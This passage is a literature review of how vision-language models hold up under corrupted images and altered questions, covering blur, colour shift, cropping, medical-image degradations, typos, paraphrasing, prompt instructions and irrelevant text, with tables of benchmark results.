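| Glass blur | 56% | 1.5 | just under 50% | 13 |

Most of these numbers are approximate, but only zoom blur lowers reading scores by more points than it lowers GQA scores. The paper's findings on glass blur are also inconsistent: it is the mildest blur for reading in the detailed results but one of the most harmful in the overall analysis.

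Reading may have held up so well because the prompt already contained words from the image. LLaVA's test script for TextVQA adds a list of words that text-recognition software found in the clean image. If Usama and colleagues used that script, the model could have copied answers from the prompt even when blur made the writing unreadable. This is a guess, because they describe the input as just an image and a question. Running the same prompts without the images would test it.

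Usama and colleagues explain their results through spatial frequencies. Attention, the operation that combines information from different patches in a transformer, takes a weighted average. They argue that this averaging makes the model rely on low frequencies, so corruptions that leave those frequencies intact do little damage. This explanation fits the small effects of brightness changes and JPEG compression.

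The idea that models pay little attention to high frequencies fits the noise results less well. Such models should also ignore fine-grained noise, yet Usama and colleagues attribute the harm from impulse noise to its high frequencies. If fine detail can be both unimportant and disruptive, the explanation can fit almost any result. It also has trouble with elastic warping, which moves shapes around without removing many frequencies but still lowers GQA scores by 13 points.

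The experiment didn't test the account either, because Usama and colleagues did not filter pictures at chosen frequencies to see where accuracy falls. Their results also come from one model, so they can't establish a bias of transformers in general. When Wani and colleagues did confine noise to chosen frequencies, fine detail mattered about as much as coarse structure. The simpler claim that blur erases thin strokes still holds, because it depends only on what blur does to pixels.

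### Documents, charts and tables

*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) provides better evidence that blur hurts reading. Its pilot study tested six models on 100 questions about text-rich images, using 18 types of corruption. (OCR, or optical character recognition, means reading text from an image.) The researchers adjusted each corruption until the image had changed by a fixed amount on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that compares a neural network's features for two images. This makes corruption types easier to compare than using their parameter values would.

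Pixelation reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 46% relative to their accuracy on clean images, and glass blur reduced it by 45%. Motion, defocus and zoom blur reduced it by 24% to 29%, the three kinds of noise by 9% to 14%, and darkening, reduced contrast, fog and frost by 6% or less. For a similar amount of visible change, corruptions that smear or break up strokes did by far the most harm.

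Cheng and colleagues then built OCR-Robust, a benchmark of 812 questions. OCR1.0 has 482 questions about documents, receipts, street signs, handwriting, screenshots and written mathematics problems. OCR2.0 has 330 questions about 150 charts, 100 tables and 80 geometry diagrams. They kept five corruptions, each at three strengths: glass blur, motion blur, elastic warping, snow and colour shift. Colour shift slides the red, green and blue layers 3 to 5 pixels apart, like a badly aligned print. They left out pixelation because it made characters unrecognisable at moderate strength.

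They score robustness with two kinds of retention, the share of clean accuracy $A_0$ that survives corruption $c$ at level $s$. The average over the 15 conditions is

$$\text{RCR} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c,s}\min\left(\frac{A_{c,s}}{A_0},\,1\right),$$

and worst-case retention is

$$\text{WCR} = \frac{\min_{c,s} A_{c,s}}{A_0}.$$

The cap at 1 stops a lucky gain in one condition from hiding a loss in another. Results for five of the 18 systems show the range:

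| System | OCR1.0: clean | Average retention | Worst case | OCR2.0: clean | Average retention | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 80.7% | 98.6% | 92.0% | 71.5% | 98.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7% | 91.1% | 79.9% | 71.8% | 87.6% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 79.7% | 96.1% | 87.5% | 78.2% | 89.2% | 62.4% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.8% | 93.9% | 83.8% | 55.5% | 91.2% | 73.8% |
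| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 + GPT-5.1 | 52.9% | 90.2% | 75.3% | 26.4% | 98.2% | 80.5% |

Cheng and colleagues report that worst-case retention averages 83% on documents and similar pictures but 68% on charts, tables and diagrams. Average retention differs much less, at 94% and 91%, because only a few corruptions sharply reduce accuracy on charts and tables. Colour shift is one of the main ones. At the highest level of colour shift, several models lost over 40% of their clean accuracy on OCR2.0.

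Charts are probably more vulnerable than text because they contain less redundancy. A reader who misses two letters of a word in a receipt can infer them from the rest, but one who can't tell which line in a chart is orange can't work it out from the other lines. Tables are also easy to misread, since slipping to the next row gives a wrong answer. Shifting an image's colour layers apart puts fringes on thin lines and makes them harder to match to the legend, while black letters stay readable if their strokes are a few times thicker than the shift.

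Cheng and colleagues did not isolate this cause. They report one score for charts, tables and geometry together, so the contribution of each is unclear. Image size could also matter. If the charts are smaller than the document scans, a shift of 5 pixels does relatively more damage to them.

The last system in the table differs from the others because GPT-5.1 never sees the image and answers only from the text that PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 extracts from it. It keeps 98% of its accuracy on OCR2.0 only because that accuracy is already low on clean images. Extracting the text from a chart loses much of its layout, even when the image is uncorrupted.

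The finding that clean accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness holds for OCR2.0, one half of the benchmark. There, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking beats Gemini-3-Flash by 7 points on clean pictures, but in their worst conditions Qwen scores 49% and Gemini 62%. Across all 18 systems, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and worst-case retention is only 0.05 on OCR2.0. On OCR1.0 it is 0.76, so for documents the more accurate systems tend to be more robust.

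A small follow-up tested GPT-5.1 on OCR1.0 with two corruptions applied to the same image. Pixelation and snow together lowered accuracy by 12.7 points, almost twice the sum of their separate effects. Pixelation coarsens the strokes and snow covers some of them, so the model has less to guess from. For most other pairs, the combined effect was roughly the sum of the separate effects, or the difference was too small to interpret.

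### Diagrams in chemistry and mathematics

A blurred or noisy picture still retains some information from every region. In *BRUCE*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) also tested pictures with whole regions missing. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions with scientific pictures from three sources: chemistry questions from ScienceQA, harder chemistry questions from MMJEE, and mathematics questions from MathVista.

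In one test, the whole picture is corrupted at four levels of severity. Gaussian blur rises from 1 to 4 pixels, contrast falls from 90% to 30%, rotation grows from 5 to 20 degrees, and a centre crop removes from 20% to 80% of the content. In the other test, Rehman and Shafique cut away a growing strip, up to 80% of the picture, starting from the top, bottom, left or right edge. If accuracy collapses when the cutting starts from one edge but not when it starts from another, the evidence was probably near the edge that led to the collapse. On ScienceQA, cutting from right to left was the most harmful for five of the seven models.

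They summarise this second test in a score, T-RCI, that averages five terms. One of them is the amount of picture removed, which is the same for every model, and three others are different ways of registering lost accuracy or new errors. The accuracies themselves are easier to interpret:

| Benchmark and model | Clean | Whole-picture corruptions | Directional crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA, GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 80.3% | 70.0% |
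| ScienceQA, Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.5% | 43.6% | 68.7% |
| ScienceQA, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.0% | 53.5% | 18.4% |
| MMJEE, GPT-4.1 | 21.7% | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| MMJEE, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 13.6% |
| MMJEE, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.5% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| MathVista, GPT-4.1 | 60.2% | 58.2% | 59.7% |
| MathVista, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 32.0% | 34.5% | 11.4% |

As one might expect, blur and rotation lowered GPT-4.1's scores only slightly, while cropping out part of the image lowered them by 15 points on ScienceQA and 9 on MMJEE. Cropping barely changed its score on MathVista, which suggests that it could answer many of those questions from the text or from a small part of the picture.

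Claude's results make little sense as a measure of vision. Cropping can't add evidence, yet Claude scored 10 points higher on cropped ScienceQA pictures than on complete ones, and its MMJEE score rose from 0% to 13.6%. Rehman and Shafique reject an implementation error as the explanation, partly because repeated runs gave the same result. But they ran the models with randomness switched off, so a fault in extracting the answer letter would also repeat. Claude may have written long solutions to the complete questions and hit the length limit before giving a letter.

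Gemini's scores on cropped pictures have a similar problem. They fall to 18% and 11%, lower than a model would normally get by guessing at random on multiple-choice questions. Gemini may have declined to choose an answer, in which case the scoring would count a sensible reply like "the diagram is cut off" as an error.

The comparison is also small and uneven. The MMJEE percentages are consistent with only 46 questions, so GPT-4.1's 21.7% is ten correct answers, with a standard error of 6 points. On the other two benchmarks, most models' scores are consistent with 94 and 540 questions, respectively, but Gemini's are consistent only with a different number, such as 50. The results are a reasonable demonstration of directional cropping but a poor basis for ranking the three models.

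### Medical images

Medical images come with damage of their own, which photographs of stations never show. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *MedQ-Deg*, tested 40 models on 24,894 question-answer pairs about seven kinds of image, including CT, MRI, X-ray and tissue slides. Their 18 types of degradation fall into five groups:

- seven artefacts of particular techniques, such as streaks in a CT scan built from too few angles, or blood cells lying over a tissue sample
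- two kinds of movement, rotation and shifting
- three changes of intensity: brightness, exposure and contrast
- two kinds of noise
- four kinds of blur or low resolution

Each type of damage has two levels, L1 and L2, plus a clean version, L0. Three radiologists viewed every type across a continuous range of strengths and set L1 where the features needed for diagnosis were still intact, and L2 where diagnosis was difficult but still feasible. The levels therefore reflect how the damage affects diagnosis, unlike the parameter scales of ImageNet-C and its successors.

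| Model | L0 (clean) | L1 | L2 | Points lost at L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-78B | 74.0% | 72.5% | 68.6% | 5.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 71.4% | 69.9% | 65.2% | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 70.3% | 69.1% | 64.3% | 6.0 |
| Hulu-Med-14B (medical) | 70.0% | 70.2% | 65.4% | 4.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 61.0% | 58.9% | 52.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.6% | 58.3% | 52.9% | 6.8 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 54.9% | 53.1% | 49.2% | 5.7 |
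| Janus-Pro-7B | 45.3% | 45.2% | 42.2% | 3.1 |

Over all 40 models, the average loss is 1.2 points at L1 and 5.8 at L2. These results don't support the "cliff effect" followed by collapse that Liu and colleagues describe. Losses of 3 to 9 points are not a collapse, and a drop between two levels can't establish a cliff, because the distance between the levels depends on where the radiologists set them. Models trained for medicine had no consistent advantage.

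The kind of damage matters more here than in the overall average. Averaged over models and both levels, scores fell by 2.0 points with changes of intensity, 3.0 with blur and low resolution, 3.2 with noise, 4.6 with movement and 5.4 with technical artefacts. Rotation makes up 91% of the movement cases, although moderate rotation did little harm on general photographs. Scans usually have a standard orientation, so tilted scans may be rarer in training data than tilted photographs.

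Damage to the images lowered accuracy most on recognising anatomy, by 4.5 points on average, and least on questions about treatment. Liu and colleagues call treatment the most resilient skill, but the models answer only about 20% of those questions correctly on damaged images, so they had little accuracy to lose.

The degradations are simulated, but Liu and colleagues also ran the models on 2,000 questions about images with real defects. The models' ranking changed only slightly. This supports using the benchmark to choose between models, but it doesn't show that a real defect would lower scores by 5.8 points.

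### Confidence as quality falls

In medicine, a model that can detect when a scan is too poor to interpret is safer than one that guesses well. Liu and colleagues therefore asked each question ten times and measured how consistent the answers were. Their confidence score is one minus the uncertainty measure $S$ that Sui and colleagues used, calculated from the ten answers instead of the model's own probabilities. It is 1 when all ten answers agree and 0 when they spread evenly over the options. The calibration shift, which is average confidence minus accuracy, was positive for every model and grew from L0 to L2, so the models' answers stayed more consistent than their accuracy justified. Liu and colleagues call this an "AI Dunning-Kruger Effect", after the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves.

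The name is stronger than the measurement supports. The criterion requires only that the gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't shrink. If accuracy fell from 70% to 64% and confidence from 90% to 85%, the gap would grow from 20 points to 21, and the model would count as an example even though it had become less confident. Consistency is also an indirect measure of confidence, because a model that habitually chooses option B would also give ten matching answers.

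Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, point out that the models in this test had no way to decline to answer. They added an "I don't know" option and followed individual questions through 14 levels of noise or blur, ending with a completely black picture. They used only questions that a model answered correctly and with high confidence on the clean image. Of the three models they tested, only MedGemma had enough of these questions on all three datasets. Another, Ovis, chose "I don't know" for every clean image in a set of eye photographs, so the option is useful only if a model doesn't overuse it.

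Hao and Floresca looked for the first level of corruption at which MedGemma gave confident correct answers no more often than it would have been right by always choosing the most common answer. At that level, it still committed to an answer in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of corruption. They acknowledge that some of those images may still have contained usable evidence, so these percentages don't measure how often its answers were unfounded. But the range shows that the same model can be cautious with one kind of image and quite incautious with another.

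The confidence a model states in words can behave differently. In an example in *Know What You do not Know* (2025), Claude recognises a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto and gives its confidence as 90%. As blur increases, its stated confidence falls to 80%, then 75%, then 60%, and its answers become vaguer or wrong, but it never declines to answer. GPT-4V eventually declines when asked what is on a sheep in an increasingly noisy picture. These are single examples, though a falling confidence figure gives the user at least some warning.

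### Lost information or a weak model?

The same corruption can be harmless or severe, depending on whether the evidence needed to answer the question survives. Darkening and brightening leave strokes, outlines and positions in place, so they do little harm to reading text, answering questions about objects or interpreting scans. Blur removes strokes, colour shifts make the lines of a chart hard to tell apart, and a crop can remove the bond that determines the answer to a question about a molecule.

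A model's vision is at fault for a wrong answer only if the damaged image still contains the information needed to answer correctly. Accuracy alone can't show whether it does. Human performance on the same images would be the natural comparison, but none of the four benchmarks reports it. *MedQ-Deg* comes closest. Its radiologists judged diagnosis "difficult yet feasible" at L2 and helped discard about 8% of the generated questions, in some cases because damage had destroyed the features needed for the answer. If that judgement is right, much of the 5.8-point loss reflects weakness in the models. But "difficult yet feasible" allows for some human errors too, and the radiologists did not answer the questions under test conditions.

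Without human results, a second model can partly check whether enough information remains to answer the questions. On the cropped MathVista pictures, InternVL2.5-8B fell from 71.9% to 34.4%, while GPT-4.1 stayed at about 60%, so the picture or the question evidently still held enough information for many correct answers. Models can sometimes answer from the question alone, as GPT-5.4 did for about 17% of the OCR-Robust questions. Cheng and colleagues excluded pixelation because it made their task "effectively unsolvable". However, their pilot models kept 54% of their clean accuracy under pixelation, averaged over the four levels, so some of the text must have been readable or unnecessary.

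A model's failure to recognise a corrupted image doesn't show that the visual evidence is gone. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) describes a procedure that takes images a model reliably recognises and adds blur, noise, compression and downsampling until recognition fails. It labels the result a failure of visual evidence. The model's success on the clean version rules out missing knowledge as the cause, but a person or a better model might still recognise the corrupted version.

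Rehman and Shafique sort the errors under cropping by type. Reasoning errors are the largest group, at about a third, and most of them are broken chains of steps. A model that can't see a bond will also produce a faulty chain, so the label describes how the answer went wrong more than why. About 3,400 of the errors involve missing or hidden option labels, where the model may have solved the problem but been unable to tell which letter matched its answer.

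A model can give a correct answer about a corrupted image without reading the image correctly. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which the numbers a model reads from a picture change as blur increases, yet it keeps giving the same correct difference between them. An accuracy score would rate this model as perfectly robust even though it had stopped reading the numbers from the picture.

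A cleaner design would have people answer each question from the damaged picture without having seen the clean one, and would also test the models with no picture. Questions that most people still get right, and that models can't answer from the text alone, would measure weakness in the model. Questions that nobody can answer from the damaged picture would test whether the model reports that the evidence is missing.

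## What do changes to the text alone do?

The traveller could send a sharp photograph of the departure board and still get a wrong answer because of the text. The question might contain typing errors or unusual wording. It might also come with an instruction about how to answer or an unrelated pasted paragraph. Researchers have tested all four kinds of change while keeping the image fixed.

### Typing errors and tokens

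A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, usually gives a common word its own token, but a typo can break the word up. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is one token but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". *TokSuite* (2025) reports that tokenisers that keep whole words together tend to be more vulnerable to this than those that use smaller pieces.

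*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) measured how altered text affects text-only models. Replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, depending on the tokeniser, while deleting a word changed 1.0 to 1.7. The researchers also trained four small models in the same way to judge how similar two sentences are. With 10% of characters replaced, the model that reads text character by character kept 70% of its score on unaltered text, while the three with ordinary tokens kept 49% to 55%. Deleting words affected all four about equally. This is good evidence that tokenisation causes part of the harm from typos.

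Unfamiliar token splits probably explain only part of the accuracy lost to typos. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested Qwen-2.5-7B on Chinese text that was split into single characters but otherwise unchanged. Accuracy fell from 77.8% to 74.2% on a knowledge test and from 78.8% to 76.8% on arithmetic problems. The effect may differ in Latin script, where a single letter carries less meaning than a Chinese character. A real typo also changes the letters, which leaves the model with less information.

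More frequent typos reduce accuracy more, on average. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests text-only models at corruption rates from 0.05 to 0.30. Over that range, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 61.9% to 19.1% with keyboard slips and from 54.9% to 11.2% with swapped letters. Averaged over all tasks, accuracy was 74% on clean prompts and below 40% at the highest rate of either type of typo. Inserting filler words barely changed accuracy.

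Accuracy fell much less on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, than on GSM8K. The paper's explanation is that a model can often recover damaged evidence from elsewhere in the prompt. A passage usually offers several clues, but an arithmetic problem gives each quantity once. Guessing also gets about half of BoolQ's questions right, so accuracy has less room to fall. In *LANTERN* (2026), another text-only study, typos steadily lowered accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU but had no clear effect on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Accuracy on GPQA may already have been too low to fall much.

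A multimodal model can also use the image to interpret altered text. Ryan, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning*, give the example of a question about "sknuks" beside a photograph of a skunk, which shows what the writer meant. But this works only if the image and the text share information. A photograph of a departure board can help a model interpret "platfrom", but it can't show that the traveller typed 9:40 when they meant 9:50.

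### Rephrasing and translation

A reliable model should give the same answer when a question is rephrased, since rephrasing adds no errors. To test this, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, had a language model rephrase each question ten ways and translate it into 11 languages. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "yes" to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" and "no" to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?"

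They call a question stable if the model gives the same answer to every version. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench, which pairs each question with two photographs that have different correct answers. The 27 image changes are all small and include shifts of a few pixels, slight rotations and text overlays.

| Answer stayed the same under | Share of questions | Accuracy on those questions |
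|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 67% | 85% |
| Translation | 61% | 87% |
| Image changes | 71% | 88% |
| Rephrasing and image changes | 55% | 89% |
| All three | 43% | 91% |

The model's overall accuracy was 78.7%. If it was right on 85% of the questions whose answers stayed the same under every rephrasing, it must have been right on about 66% of the questions whose answers changed. Stability is therefore a useful sign of correctness, but about one in seven of the stable answers was wrong.

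The stability of one model's answers can also help predict when another model will be right. Rosenfeld and colleagues used the stability of small open models' answers to predict which questions Gemini 2.0 Flash would get right. Their predictor identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers with 92% precision, compared with 21% at the same precision when using Gemini's own confidence. Gemini was right 82% of the time overall, so 92% precision is a moderate improvement over accepting every answer.

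Some of the apparent instability may come from bad paraphrases. In *Surprisingly Fragile*, Stewart, Horawalavithana and colleagues (2025) tested an older model, Unified-IO, on questions about photographs and scored its answers by how many words they shared with the reference answer. The score fell from 0.69 to 0.56 when they translated the questions into Russian and back, and to 0.35 when Llama 2 paraphrased them. But Llama 2's paraphrases of "What is the person holding?" include "what is the person's grip?" and "what is the person's clutch?", which no longer clearly ask for an object.

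Rewording a prompt changes the decisions of recent large models much less. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) measures the agreement between a model's decisions across different wordings of the same prompt, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.96 and GPT-5 scored 0.95, even with complicated patient histories in the prompt. LLaVA 1.5 scored 0.39 and Janus-Pro scored 0.05 in a simpler setting.

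Even the remaining changes may have little to do with wording. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's answers about video clips agreed with its original answers 82.5% to 91.7% of the time after a change of prompt. When the researchers repeated the original prompt, the answers agreed about 89% to 90% of the time, so most of the disagreement after a change of prompt could be random. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by turning off random sampling.

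### Changed instructions

Benchmarks usually follow each question with an instruction, such as "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly." In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) wrote 61 versions of this part of the prompt. They tested ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on three multiple-choice benchmarks. MMStar and MMMU-Pro use images, and MVBench uses video. Two of the open models have results only for MMStar.

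Changing only the prompt shifted accuracy by up to 15%. For the open models, repeated runs on MMStar varied by less than 0.3 points, so chance can't explain a shift of that size. The table compares the standard instruction with the average over all prompts, after removing the best and worst tenth.

| Model and benchmark | Standard instruction | Average over prompts |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-1B, MMStar | 50.0% | 43.6% |
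| InternVL2.5-38B, MMStar | 68.5% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4o, MMMU-Pro | 53.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, MMMU-Pro | 58.3% | 57.0% |

The choice of instruction can change which model scores higher. Gemini leads GPT-4o by 4.8 points with the standard instruction, but GPT-4o leads by 0.8 points on average.

Ismithdeen and colleagues conclude that proprietary models are more sensitive to wording than open ones. This sensitivity is hard to interpret as fragility because some of their prompts change the task as well as the wording. One prompt tells the model to act as a careless student who overlooks details and rushes. It halved the proprietary models' accuracy, but a model that follows that instruction is doing what the user asked. Other prompts suggest a possibly wrong answer or invite the model to reason before answering.

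The prompts with misspellings and bad punctuation are a fairer test of robustness. They generally lowered accuracy for open models but not for proprietary ones, although one of the five did lower the accuracy of the proprietary models. The errors were in the instruction, not in the question or options, so these results don't show how the models would handle a misspelled question.

Telling a model to reason before it answers can help with one kind of question and hurt with another. In *ActionLens* (2026), which tests how well models follow people's actions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 65.9% when it answered directly and 56.2% when the prompt told it to make a plan first. With the planning prompt, its accuracy rose from 39.6% to 46.0% on questions about where people were looking but fell from 76.4% to 39.6% on questions about interactions. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B scored 60.4% when it answered directly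 and 56.4% with the planning prompt, so the larger model's 5.5-point lead disappeared when both models planned first.

### Irrelevant passages

Software often adds text to a user's question, such as search results or earlier messages, and some of it has nothing to do with the image. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, tested how such text affects answers to yes-or-no questions. They took sentences of 13 to 30 words from Wikipedia articles, discarded any that seemed related to the image, and placed one after each question. They tested one version with no claim that the sentence was relevant and another with a line before it saying that the following caption was "possibly related to the image".

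They tested four models on four benchmarks, and the second version hurt Qwen2-VL-7B most:

| Qwen2-VL-7B | Accuracy, no passage | Accuracy, passage only | Accuracy, "possibly related" | Answered "yes" when right, no passage | Answered "yes" when right, "possibly related" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 87.6% | 87.8% | 60.1% | 90.6% | 21.1% |
| GQA | 82.2% | 80.8% | 62.4% | 78.7% | 30.4% |
| AMBER | 86.9% | 87.4% | 77.5% | 81.2% | 38.1% |
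| POPE | 88.3% | 87.0% | 79.9% | 81.1% | 61.3% |

The last two columns cover only questions whose correct answer is "yes". They show that the model's errors are mostly switches to "no" rather than random. The other models usually shifted the same way, although LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" more often on GQA. InternVL3 was much steadier than Qwen2-VL-7B and lost at most 3.7 points in the "possibly related" version.

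A bias towards answering "no" can do harm without lowering accuracy. About two-thirds of AMBER's questions have "no" as the correct answer, so extra "no" answers are often right. With the passage alone, InternVL3's accuracy on AMBER rose by half a point even though the model got more of the questions with "yes" as the correct answer wrong.

Wang and colleagues explain the shift through the margin between the two answers:

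$$m = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}).$$

A positive margin means "yes" and a negative one means "no". When they plotted each question's margin with the passage, $m_c$, against its margin without it, $m_0$, the points lay close to a straight line:

$$m_c \approx a\,m_0 + b.$$

For LLaVA-1.5 on POPE in the "possibly related" version, the slope $a$ is 0.55 and the offset $b$ is −1.05. The slope shrinks every margin by almost half, and the offset then pushes it towards "no". A "yes" survives only if the original margin was above

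$$-\frac{b}{a} = \frac{1.05}{0.55} \approx 1.9,$$

which means that "yes" was nearly seven times as likely as "no". Suppose the traveller asks whether there is a train at platform 4. An original margin of 1.5 becomes about −0.2, so the answer changes to "no". A margin of 3 becomes 0.6, so the answer stays "yes". As this predicts, most of the answers that changed were ones with small original margins.

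The correction inverts the same line, subtracting $b$ and dividing by $a$ to estimate the original margin. Since $a$ is positive, this is equivalent to counting any margin above −1.05 as "yes". On held-out POPE questions, the correction raised LLaVA's accuracy from 78.0% to 84.6%, compared with 86.1% without a passage. The values of $a$ and $b$ fitted on POPE also worked fairly well on the other benchmarks. Using the correction in practice would require knowing that the passage was irrelevant, because a useful passage should change some answers.

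Why the line is straight is less clear. Wang and colleagues suggest that the passage competes with the image and question for the model's attention. If the original input keeps a share $\lambda$ of the attention, the new margin is roughly

$$m_c \approx \lambda\,m_0 + (1-\lambda)\,m_C,$$

where $m_C$ is the margin that the passage would produce by itself. This accounts for both the slope and the offset. In its simplest form, it also implies that a longer passage should take more attention and lower the slope. But when they placed passages before the question, the slope rose slightly with length, from 0.70 for short passages to 0.74 for long ones. They present the argument as a motivation for the straight line and acknowledge that it isn't a complete causal explanation.

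The control tests also suggest that the passage itself is only part of the problem. On POPE, the "possibly related" line followed by a passage changed 16.5% of LLaVA's answers, but the line alone changed 13.5%. Placing the line and the passage before the question changed only 3.7%. These figures probably come from the margins, and the model's written answers changed less. Written accuracy in the "possibly related" version was 85.2%, while the control tests give 78.2%.

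The effect is smaller when the answer isn't "yes" or "no". Irrelevant passages lowered the four models' scores by at most 5.3 points on MMStar and 2.9 points on MMBench, both multiple-choice benchmarks. This makes sense if much of the damage comes from a tendency to answer "no", which has no obvious equivalent among options A to D.

### Why text strength is hard to grade

Gaussian blur has a natural order, because blurring a blurred picture again gives the same result as one stronger blur. The stronger version contains nothing that the milder one lacks. Edits to a question have no such order, as three versions of "Which platform does the 9:40 leave from?" show:

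| Edited question | Edit distance | Words edited | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which platfrom does the 9:40 laeve form? | 6 | 3 of 7 | Unchanged |
| Which platform does the 9:40 depart from? | 4 | 1 of 7 | Unchanged |
| Which platform does the 9:50 leave from? | 1 | 1 of 7 | May change |

Edit distance is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. It ranks the first edit as the strongest and the last as the weakest. The share of edited words is the same for the last two edits. Yet only the last edit changes which train the question is about.

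Embedding distance is meant to follow meaning more closely than counts of edits do. A model represents each sentence as a list of numbers, and the distance between the lists for the original and altered text measures the change. The two measures can disagree. Tao and colleagues found that, for the same number of changed tokens, a word edit moved a model's representation about three times as far as a character edit, so an edit that changes more tokens can move the representation less.

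The ranking also depends on what the tester compares the text with. Stewart and colleagues ranked ten paraphrases of "What is the person holding?" by similarity to the original question and then by similarity to the picture. The two top-three lists had no paraphrase in common. "What is the person's hold?" ranked as most similar to the question, while "what object is the person gripping?", a better paraphrase, made neither list.

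The same percentage can also mean different amounts of damage for different edits. If a program replaces each character with a 10% chance, it alters about 41% of five-letter words, because $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$. If it deletes each word with a 10% chance, it affects only 10% of them. The studies also measure severity in different units. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) grades typos and deleted words by probability but shuffled phrases by the number of swaps. *STRONG-VLA* (2026), a study of models that control robots, grades some edits by the share of corrupted elements but doesn't grade misleading instructions added to the text, because they have no clear order of severity.

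Typos allow a partial solution because a tester can keep the typos from each level and add more at the next, which isn't possible with rephrasings.

### Are models more sensitive to text than to images?

*Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2023), an influential early comparison, found that corrupted text reduced accuracy more than corrupted images did. The study tested two small models, CLIP-BART and CLIP-T5, on 96 image corruptions and 87 text corruptions. It adapted the models to each task with 11 methods, some of which retrain the whole language model and others only a small added part. At the highest severity, a fully retrained CLIP-BART kept 85% of its clean accuracy on VQAv2 with corrupted images and 74% with corrupted text. On GQA, it kept 89% and 67%. Among the text corruptions, character edits reduced accuracy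 most.

Two features of the test favoured this result. The models kept more than half of their accuracy on the question-answering tasks when the image was blank, so they relied heavily on the text. Some text corruptions also deleted nouns or verbs, which can remove what the question asks about. The average combines edits with very different effects. On VQAv2, retention varied by about 22 percentage points across the text corruptions, compared with 5 across the image corruptions.

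*PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found much more even results in 22 later models. It tested six changes to the text and five to the image, and rescaled accuracy so that 0 means random guessing and 1 means perfect. The average score on the original questions was 0.49.

| Change that keeps the answer | Rescaled accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question turned into an instruction | 0.46 |
| Shorter question | 0.45 |
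| Longer question | 0.42 |
| Blurred image | 0.46 |
| Rotated image | 0.44 |
| Brightened image | 0.39 |

Schmalfuss and colleagues conclude that models are about as vulnerable to changes in the text as to changes in the image. Like rankings of image corruptions, this conclusion depends on how strong the changes were. Scores fell most when a change altered the meaning and therefore the correct answer. Replacing a word with its opposite, such as "longer" with "shorter", lowered the score to 0.24, and swapping the correct image for another lowered it to 0.33.

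Newer models don't show a general weakness to changes in text. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) reports how often four models changed their answer about a lesion's location in a series of medical images. With one type of scan, rephrasing the question changed 12.5% of GPT-5.4's answers, while reversing the order of the images changed 28.4%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 12.4% and 13.5%. Reversing the images changed more answers than rephrasing the question in every comparison reported, although the percentages suggest that each comparison used fewer than 100 cases.

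These results concern rewording, one of the milder changes to text. Heavy typing errors, the most harmful kind of change to text in 2023, may still do more damage than a blurred photograph.

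## What happens when the image and the question are altered together?

The traveller's request combines a blurred photograph with a misspelled question. If blur alone costs a model 2 points of accuracy and typing errors alone cost it another 2, the two together might cost 4 points, or more, or less. The interaction is the joint drop minus the sum of the two separate drops:

$$I = \Delta_{\text{joint}} - (\Delta_{\text{image}} + \Delta_{\text{text}}).$$

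If $I$ is zero, the damage is additive. If $I$ is positive, altering the image and the question together does more damage than the sum of the two separate effects, and if $I$ is negative, altering both does less.

### On average, the damage adds up

Wan and Wang paired 20 image settings with 20 text settings, so their results give the average interaction directly. There are as many image tests as text tests, so the mean image drop plus the mean text drop equals twice the mean drop across all single-modality tests.

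| Model | Clean accuracy | Single-modality accuracy | Joint accuracy | Sum of separate drops | Joint drop | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 41.33% | 40.00% | 38.58% | 2.66 | 2.75 | +0.09 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.13% | 67.90% | 66.63% | 2.46 | 2.50 | +0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 71.47% | 69.38% | 67.28% | 4.18 | 4.19 | +0.01 |
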